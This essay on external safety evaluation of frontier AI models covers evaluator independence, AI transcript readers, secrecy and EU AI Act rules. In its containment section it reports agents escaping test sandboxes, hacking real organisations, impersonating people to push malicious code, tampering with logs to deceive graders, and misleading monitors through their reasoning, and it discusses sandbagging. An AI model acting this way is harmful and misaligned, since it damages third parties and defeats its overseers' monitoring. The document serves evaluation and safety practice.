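The paper has twelve authors, most of them from the research group Active Site, and many other contributors. An independent statistician carried out the random assignment. Two coordinators who knew the group assignments collected samples and mixed them before passing them to staff who didn't. A separate three-member committee, also blind to the assignments, decided who had attended enough sessions. The original plan specified a statistical test that is unreliable with very few successes, so the team replaced it with an exact test before learning who was in which group.

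An institutional review board, which protects research participants, approved the protocol, and the trial had a biosafety committee. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results. The researchers also kept the tasks biologically unconnected and used harmless materials, so no participant made a dangerous virus or practised the whole procedure.

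The work took place in a fully equipped biosafety level 2 laboratory, a standard for moderately hazardous material. The two groups needed separate rooms. Study laptops and network filters blocked one group from using language models. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which comes to about 22,600 hours in total.

No evaluator could run a trial like this in the days before a release. The paper appeared six months after the last session, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the final two weeks. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate. It is little evidence of how much help GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would give. It may stay useful for longer as a check on cheaper tests, since the models in the trial had done very well on written biology benchmarks.

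### Scarce people and secret knowledge

Few people can both build a scaffold and judge a virology protocol, so evaluators usually have to pair specialists. The pairs need time together, because an engineer who doesn't understand the biology can't tell which failures are worth investigating, and a biologist who has never worked with agents may blame the model for a fault in its tools.

The teams reported for individual projects are small, from the three or four people in the sandbagging contest to the six that METR and Apollo each have inside a developer. The same experts also have to fill several roles. Four SecureBio staff helped with Hong and colleagues' trial, and one of them, Jasper Götting, also sat on the attendance committee. He is the first author of a virology test for language models that the researchers used in choosing which models to include.

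Evaluators' backgrounds vary more than their job titles suggest. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, came from nuclear safety. He told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

Some knowledge is scarce because governments keep it secret. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, Ee and colleagues suggest that developers may have to work with the agencies that hold most of the classified expertise, or pay more to attract suitable specialists. But higher pay doesn't give specialists a security clearance, so a private team may be able to test only what is already public.

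An expert with a security clearance may recognise that a model's answer reveals a secret step in weapon design but be unable to explain this to colleagues without clearance. The engineers then can't improve the test around that step, and readers of the public report have to accept the verdict without the reasons. A mixed team should agree beforehand on what its cleared members can report, even if it is only a grade on a fixed scale.

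### AI systems doing evaluators' work

Evaluators already give some of this work to AI systems. Apollo said in 2024 that it increasingly used models to help write test scenarios. Evaluators now also use models to read transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, searched transcripts from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 for signs of sandbagging.

AI saves the most staff time on reading transcripts. People would need 750 working days to read all 12,000. If the tested model cheated in 1% of them, an AI reader that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs would leave 346 transcripts for people to check, which would take about 22 working days. It would miss 12 of the 120 cases of cheating.

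The team can't easily find those 12. If people check 300 random transcripts that the AI reader passed, they have only about a 27% chance of finding even one. A better check is to plant transcripts known to contain cheating. If the AI reader catches all of 50 planted cases, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of cases like them. This check doesn't show whether the AI reader catches kinds of cheating that nobody thought to plant.

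An AI reader's errors may also be harder to correct than a tired person's, because they can match the tested model's errors. If both models have learned the same false claim about a chemical reaction, the reader will mark a useless protocol as correct. A reader trained to avoid hazardous subjects may refuse to grade the most important answers, and poorly written software could record those refusals as low scores. A capable model might also write an answer to mislead the reader, particularly if it identifies the reader as a copy of itself. Using a reader from a different developer reduces some of these risks, though models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

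AI systems are therefore most useful for work that a person can check quickly, such as finding when a tool crashed. They are least suited to judging whether a new model can do more than existing models, because the person reading the answer may not understand it. The Hugging Face investigators had a low opinion of their AI agents' judgement, which is consistent with this.

### Independence as a qualification

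An evaluator's ties to the developer can affect both the accuracy of a test and public trust in it. Apollo argues that red-teaming works only if the developer doesn't know the methods. Otherwise the developer's staff may, even unconsciously, train the model to pass without fixing the underlying danger. Evaluators who are friends with developers can reveal the methods by accident. Apollo also cites the Boeing 737 MAX. Investigators of two fatal crashes found problems with how much of the aircraft's safety assurance work had in effect passed to the manufacturer.

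This argument is in some tension with embedded evaluation, which Apollo now also practises. Evaluators who share an office and computer systems with the developer's staff will find it harder to keep their tests private. They learn about the company but are less able to surprise it, so it seems sensible to have other evaluators who stay outside and keep their methods secret.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several kinds of financial ties: dependence on contracts from one company, equity or bonuses linked to a company's performance, and the prospect of a later job there. Equity is a particular problem in AI because evaluators often recruit from the developers, whose former employees may be unable to sell their shares for some time. The paper compares the risk to the case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees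 from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

Even without any of these ties, a developer that chooses its evaluators has influence over them, because it can choose someone else next time. Ee and colleagues wanted outside evaluators to have enough authority over the scope and methods of their tests. Ideally, they also wanted a separate body to hold evaluators to standards on conflicts of interest. Neither is yet the norm. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and their infrastructure partners are writing the rules, which critics compare to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

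### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) describes a partnership in which Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to lead work that includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic chose Accenture for its knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

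Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. The companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR reported that Accenture's other work with Anthropic promotes the use of its AI tools by large companies. A damaging safety finding could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

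On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter that Tom's Guide attributes to a group of evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports the letter's minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the evaluators' findings.

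Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, unless the joint group is too small to count as significant. It doesn't obviously fail the others. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, but the letter rules out only payment that depends on the findings, and neither company has announced such an arrangement.

When NPR asked Anthropic and Accenture about the conflict, Anthropic didn't respond and Accenture referred to press releases that didn't mention it. Anthropic had already defended the funding in its announcement, saying that the work was urgent and that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also says the arrangement isn't exclusive. Anthropic will use other evaluators and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

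A large firm has one advantage as an evaluator, because Anthropic's fees are presumably a small part of Accenture's income, whereas a small non-profit could collapse if it lost one big client. Having several evaluators also makes it more likely that one will report what another leaves out. But neither point removes the incentive created by the joint business group, and work for other developers could give Accenture another reason to want a reputation as an agreeable evaluator. Pooled funding would help only partly if each developer still chose who received the money.

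Anthropic later published requirements for evaluators, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists as expertise, economic and operational independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with economic independence, though much depends on how separate Faculty's evaluators are from that group.

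Critics have questioned METR too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. NPR reported that METR has disclosed other ties. It works in a research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Under its new policy on conflicts of interest, METR weighs "required skills and potential bias".

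The field is so small that evaluators probably have to weigh expertise against independence. A blanket ban on people who used to work for developers would exclude many of those who understand how the models work. Evaluators can still keep anyone with equity in a company off evaluations of its models, keep close friends of its staff out of the final judgement, and give someone without ties the authority to publish a dissent. Disclosure alone is weaker, because readers learn that a bias may exist but not how much it changed the result.

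### Whether six people can cover a large developer

METR's six-person team at Anthropic has drawn criticism and praise from people in computer security. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside large banks. Krell replied that those banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for, but didn't address the team's size.

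Krell is right about the volume. Six people working 220 days a year have 1,320 working days between them. Reading the 12,000 transcripts in the earlier example would take more than half of those days, for one evaluation of one model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends assessing risks across the whole organisation as well as in single systems, which also requires people who understand management and compliance.

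Whether six people are enough depends on what they are trying to establish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which evaluators check how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods. Six experienced people can plausibly check a developer's argument on one risk, as METR has done with smaller teams. They could not build and run independent tests for hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and few groups of six would include experts in all four.

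Such a team can examine a wider range of records by choosing them at random instead of reading what staff suggest. Suppose Anthropic had 2,000 internal incident reports, and 5% of them described the same safeguard failure. A random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. If only one report described the failure, the chance would be 3%, and the team would have to rely on an employee to mention it.

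## Containing the tests and protecting secrets

Testing a model for dangerous abilities creates some of the danger the tests are meant to measure. Evaluators run a capable model with its classifiers off, often give it a command line and other tools, and tell it to break into something. Hard tasks encourage the model to keep trying routes that nobody planned. Tests also involve many runs, which makes rare behaviour more likely to occur at least once. If a model strays onto outside systems in one run in 10,000, there is a 39% chance that it will do so at least once in 5,000 runs.

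Successful tests also leave behind working exploits or detailed laboratory protocols. In biology, the model mostly produces text, so containment largely means controlling who can read the answers. In cybersecurity, the model can do damage by itself. In 2026, models under test reached real systems from environments run by OpenAI, a contractor and the British government.

### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

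OpenAI built and ran the environment from which its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products while they worked on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. They had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software that was connected to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to reach the internet.

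Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents used an improvised message board to share what they found, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. OpenAI acknowledges that its on-call staff nevertheless advised against stopping the run. OpenAI repaired the service after an outage on 4 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, after another alert.

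OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The monitor wasn't running on these tests. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The outside investigation could explain little about why. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the decision of 27 June.

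OpenAI has since blocked ExploitGym, strengthened the isolation of its test environments and locked away the weights of the internal research model mainly responsible. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in any test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

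### Anthropic's models at Irregular

Anthropic's incidents began in an environment built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in six old evaluation runs. In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. Anthropic discovered the breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 old runs. It stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review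 began, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

Spot checks would probably have missed such rare events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

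Anthropic's larger review also missed a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already criticised Anthropic because the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months.

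Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. After further study, it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the four breaches would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

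Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that a few unnamed customers' models attacked the same real website. Irregular traces the later disclosures to this one scenario. By Anthropic's account, however, its first three incidents arose in three different scenarios, so a better name for the fictional company would not have prevented them all.

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to check the environment. It disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone may register a matching web address after the engineers write the scenario.

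### The UK institute's 122 runs

UK AISI ran its own environment and deliberately gave the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions online that later agents found and used.

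In the most serious case, an agent posed as several invented people to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. The actions began on 25 July, but the institute noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then ended every run within an hour.

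The institute found faults in its own preparation. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to infer that no permitted solution existed. The prompt also lacked an instruction to stay away from real people and systems, which hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. The institute now requires a justification for any internet access. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

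### A checklist before the first run

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after these incidents, and briefly paused its internal ones. By 31 August it had resumed both. It now asks every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of containment practices. An evaluator who can't contain the model may therefore not get access to it. A pause of a few weeks could also use up the whole testing period before a release.

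The checklist below combines Anthropic's practices with the lessons of the three cases.

| Item | What should be true before the first run | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | People and models have tried to get out, including through shared services, and failed | OpenAI's agents got out through a software service, and Anthropic's through an open connection |
| Named responsibility | One person answers for the network settings, and every party has the same written description of them | Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of internet access |
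| Tasks and targets | Someone has confirmed a permitted solution to each task, and no fictional name matches a real one | Agents with no permitted solution looked elsewhere, and one model attacked a namesake |
| Scope | The prompt lists permitted targets and actions, and gives limits as instructions | Anthropic's prompt made a false claim about the environment and set no limits on where to search |
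| Live monitoring | The monitor has caught a planted violation and ended the run | UK AISI noticed after three days, and Anthropic after months |
| Stop procedure | Someone on duty can end all runs, has a deadline for deciding, and needs another person's approval to restart | OpenAI let a run continue after an alert |
| Contacts | The team can reach a named person at the developer at any hour, and knows who will warn outsiders | Anthropic needed three days to notify those affected after identifying the breaches |

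A failed escape attempt is weak evidence that the environment is secure unless the attacker tried hard. Anthropic wants evaluators to have the tested model look for ways out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. That is sensible because the tested model may be the most capable attacker available, but a model that sandbags could find a weakness and not report it. Human testers and other models should therefore search too, and repeat the search whenever the environment changes.

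Anthropic recommends stating the scope as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If containment fails, the first instruction still applies, but the second statement becomes false and the model may mistake the real internet for part of the simulation. OpenAI found that its product's scaffold and system prompt could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Evaluators can state clear limits in the prompt and still leave the classifiers off. They should record the wording, because testing whether a model strays without being told not to would need a different prompt.

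Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic found that its newer offline monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A rule that ends a run after any connection to an unlisted address doesn't depend on the model's explanation. Evaluators also need to keep the logs where the agents can't reach them. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to deceive the automatic grader, though these attempts didn't affect the records its monitors used. In October, METR argued for treating such observation tools as security-critical infrastructure.

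False alarms are harder to avoid in a hacking test than elsewhere, because the permitted work looks like an attack. The budget for Larch 2 is 800 runs of 400 steps each. If a monitor wrongly flags one step in 10,000 and ends the run each time, the evaluators will lose about 31 runs. Long runs are the most likely to end this way, and they may include the model's best work. Evaluators should repeat any run ended by a false alarm instead of counting it as a failure.

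Testing a model without internet access can also understate its ability, since attackers can look things up and download tools. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential to a realistic test. Evaluators can often copy the necessary manuals and software into the environment beforehand, which is safer than opening a connection. If they still need the internet, they should first show that they can detect and stop a run that goes outside its permitted scope. A team that can't do this should run the test offline and limit its conclusion to attackers without internet access.

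### Secrets on both sides

Developers worry that outside evaluators will leak weights, designs or release plans, while evaluators worry that their test questions will end up in a model's training data. Depending on the test, this can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. If a model can answer 20% of a set of hard biology questions and has memorised the answers to another 30%, it will score 50%, which overstates its ability. A test of refusals can err towards safety instead. A model that normally refuses 60% of dangerous requests will refuse 80% of those on the test if its developer has trained it to refuse half of the test's requests.

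In *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call protecting both parties "mutual privacy". They argue that outside evaluation can't be effective without it, and that current arrangements are particularly poor at protecting evaluators.

On-site work and restricted APIs both have this imbalance. They keep the weights on the developer's machines, but the evaluators' questions end up there too. The developer can promise not to store the questions, but the evaluators can't easily check that it keeps the promise.

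Evaluators can look for signs of a leak by comparing a model's scores on old questions with its scores on new ones of equal difficulty. If a model gets 60 of 100 old questions right and only 40 of 100 new ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The new questions are no longer secret once they have been used, so evaluators need a reserve that they use sparingly.

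A secure enclave could prevent some leaks. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. A test in an enclave would work as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the test software and on what results may leave the enclave.
2. The processor signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and each side checks that it matches the agreed version.
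3. The developer sends encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results, such as a score for each subject.

The enclave could also compute a hash of the weights. Evaluators could then confirm that two tests used the same checkpoint without relying on the developer's word. They would need the same proof from the servers that run the product to know that customers get that checkpoint too.

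Enclaves work best for a fixed list of questions with automatic scoring. They are harder to use for long agent tests, because evaluators have to read the transcripts to find stolen answers and broken tools. A transcript contains both sides' secrets, since the evaluator wrote the task and the developer may want to hide the model's reasoning. A leading model also runs across many chips, and the enclave has to protect every chip and the connections between them. Both sides have to trust the chips' manufacturer. Cryptographic methods that compute directly on encrypted data reduce the need for this trust, but they are far too slow for leading models.

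Mutual privacy can also conflict with containment. If the developer can't see the test, it can't watch for an escape. The live monitor would have to run inside the enclave, and the two sides would have to agree in advance on what it may report and when it may end a run. For now, on-site work and restricted APIs are more practical for most dangerous-capability tests, even though they protect the evaluators' secrets less well.

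### Security at the evaluator

An evaluator who works for several developers holds secrets belonging to all of them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as the title of a calendar event on a meeting-room display, or a bet on a prediction market. Even denying that METR has access to one model can leak information, because people may then take silence about another model as a sign that METR has access to that one. These rules reduce leaks, but restricting access also leaves fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake in an evaluation.

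METR published this account in February 2026. The next month, attackers stole one of METR's API keys from a personal cloud server on which a researcher was running agents. A flaw in the researcher's application had silently switched off the login check (METR, 2026). METR's rules for approved devices did little to protect the key, because it was on a machine METR didn't control.

Over three weeks the attackers used credits worth about $600,000. METR didn't notice the extra use because its own evaluations often produced heavy traffic and strange errors. A developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill to alert METR and no spending limit on the key. Free credits therefore create a security risk as well as a possible conflict of interest.

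In May, hackers began probing METR's systems, apparently for money and perhaps for access to leading models. METR shut down nearly all of its public services while it investigated. At the time, its public transcript viewer had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data. Someone had accidentally included outputs from sensitive models in the viewer's database, which was supposed to hold nothing sensitive. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered it.

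METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead, shortened the life of its access credentials and added spending alerts where possible. The stolen key worked only for models that anyone could already buy access to. A key to a model without safeguards would let a thief misuse it directly, so evaluators should ask for keys that work only from approved machines and expire when the test ends.

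### Handling hazardous results

Before testing begins, the team should decide who may read dangerous outputs, where to store them, and which results it must report to the developer at once. Most readers need only a score for each subject, but the developer's safeguards team may need the full answers to block similar ones.

If a model finds a new software vulnerability, evaluators should tell the software's maker first and publish after a fix is available. OpenAI disclosed one of the flaws in its package service to the maker on 6 July, seven weeks before publishing its report. Before publishing, UK AISI notified GitHub, where the agent had approached the maintainer. Pathogens can't be patched like software, so a working biological protocol may remain dangerous indefinitely, and evaluators may never be able to publish the details.

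Publishing transcripts can also harm the victims of an incident. Anthropic initially withheld most of its transcripts to protect the breached organisations, but promised METR access to all of them. Outside reviewers could then check the company's account without revealing the organisations' weaknesses to the public.

Deleting hazardous transcripts soon after a test would reduce the damage from a later theft, but it would also destroy evidence. Anthropic found the January breach only because it still had the transcripts in August. A better compromise is to keep transcripts encrypted and offline, and to set a fixed date for deciding whether to delete them.

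If the evaluator uses another developer's AI system to read transcripts, that developer receives both hazardous material and the secrets of the developer whose model is being tested. The evaluator can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model may read the transcripts less well.

A model that evaluators have fine-tuned for a dangerous task is itself hazardous. The access agreement should state who holds its weights after the test and, if the parties decide to delete them, who confirms that no copies remain.

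## What standards and laws require, and what a report must disclose

Most outside evaluators bargain with the developer for access, time and information, and the developer usually has the stronger position. The European Union's AI Act now limits that bargaining. It requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

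The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes one way of meeting these duties. It is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can choose another way of doing so. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta hasn't signed.

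### What signatories of the EU Code promise

Appendix 3 of the European Commission's Code contains the detailed rules on testing. They apply to the full risk assessment that a signatory makes before releasing a model, but not to quick automated checks during training.

Signatories to the Code promise elicitation that is at least "state of the art" and that reduces the risk that the test is too weak or that the model sandbags. The Code gives fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompt engineering as examples of elicitation. At a minimum, evaluators must match what the attackers in the threat model could do to draw out the model's abilities, as well as the tools and scaffolding that the developer expects customers to use.

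In its rules on protecting model weights, the Code describes outside attackers who don't work for a state as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Ten people put in about 600 working days in three months, ten times as many as three evaluators put in over 20 business days. To match such attackers, the evaluators would have to make up the difference with earlier preparation and with access that the attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model.

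Under the Code, evaluation teams should get "adequate" access to the model, including, where appropriate, its activations, gradients, logits and chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, the system prompt, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method. The Code also provides for enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and for engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would lower a score.

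Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the hazard. The Code suggests several signs that a person is qualified: a PhD or equivalent experience, the design of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. These are only indications, and a biologist could qualify on these grounds without having done the laboratory step that the threat model depends on.

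The Code requires that evaluators have enough time to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks and methods. Summaries usually make this sound stricter than it is, and Charnock and colleagues treat the figure as a minimum requirement. Under the Code's wording, a developer could defend a shorter period for a familiar automated test, and an evaluator could ask for far more time for a new method. The biology trial with 153 novices, for example, needed eight weeks for its laboratory sessions alone.

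Signatories also promise to bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that already counts as safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. A scaffold that fails to elicit much of the new model's ability could therefore make it qualify wrongly, and the developer would not have to bring in an outside evaluator who might notice the error. To guard against this, the Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin for measurement error.

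The other exception covers a developer that searched early but couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the evaluators then get 20 business days with the model, the developer has to open the call at least eight weeks before release.

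The Code also protects some of the evaluators' interests. Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without permission. They promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

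That limit on delay applies to testing after release. For evaluations before release, the Code says that evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, but it leaves existing confidentiality obligations in place. It may therefore be of little help to an evaluator who has signed a contract with a publication veto.

### Three standards for "appropriate"

Much of this depends on what "appropriate" means. The European Commission's glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and allows developers to get there by any of three standards:

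- Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available at the time.
- The state of the art is the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice.
- More innovative methods go beyond the state of the art.

By signing, developers recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Ordinary querying might do that for a model that fails even much easier tasks.

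Best practice is also an awkward standard because it depends on what the tested companies accept. If every developer gave outsiders one week of API access, a developer could claim that one week was best practice. That claim could be challenged, because the definition also requires the accepted practice to be the one that best assesses the risk.

### The access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3

The Code doesn't state which kinds of access meet which standard, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

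| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, several checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, classifier responses | All activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with the evaluators' own training objective, the classifiers themselves |
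| Training data | Topics and sources left out, dual-use topics left in | Nothing more | Detailed contents of the datasets and how the developer selected them |
| Deployment settings | System prompt, tools and permissions | Tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the agent scaffold |
| Internal tests | Brief statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
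| Safeguards | A list, with their design and measured performance | Nothing more | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

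A developer can give an evaluator different levels of access in different rows. METR had much of AL1's access to the model when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had only ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which is less time than any level specifies. A report should therefore give a level for each row, because a reader told only that the evaluator had "AL2 access" might not realize that the test lasted four days.

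Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping to the Code is open to dispute. They consider the Code open to interpretation, and they worked from public information, which may not reflect what developers provide. They also warn that using best practice or the state of the art isn't necessarily enough to comply, and they expect the levels to need updating as practices change.

The Code gives outside evaluators access to helpful-only models after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should normally have them before release too, since the security risks and costs are similar. The inference is reasonable, but a developer could dispute it because the Code lists these models for pre-release testing only "as appropriate".

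The boundary between AL2 and AL3 is also uncertain. Charnock and colleagues place white-box access beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model. But the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and researchers had already used white-box methods on open models to uncover hidden abilities. On that reading, some of AL3 may already be state of the art, and developers may have to provide more than the table suggests.

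The levels are least clear about time. The paper describes AL1 evaluators as having too little time to repeat tests or design their own, and AL2 evaluators as having more time, but it gives both levels the same minimum of 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues think leading developers can reach AL2 today. AL2 is also the more useful target for a claim that a model lacks a capability, because it is the lowest level that includes fine-tuning.

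### What the Commission can compel

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These powers apply whether or not a developer has signed the Code.

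Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the binding details. The Commission must specify the access it wants and the deadline. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, it can ask for an API, source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, or the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

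An outside evaluator could not insist on such terms in a private agreement. The terms must still suit the evaluation's objectives, so a demand for the model's weights would be hard to justify if ordinary queries could answer the question.

The Commission can also make the developer stop logging the Commission's tests where this is necessary to keep them confidential. The Commission's experts would then need to monitor any dangerous test live themselves, since the developer could no longer watch for an escape.

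Developers don't choose these experts, though they can object to them. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, none of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert.

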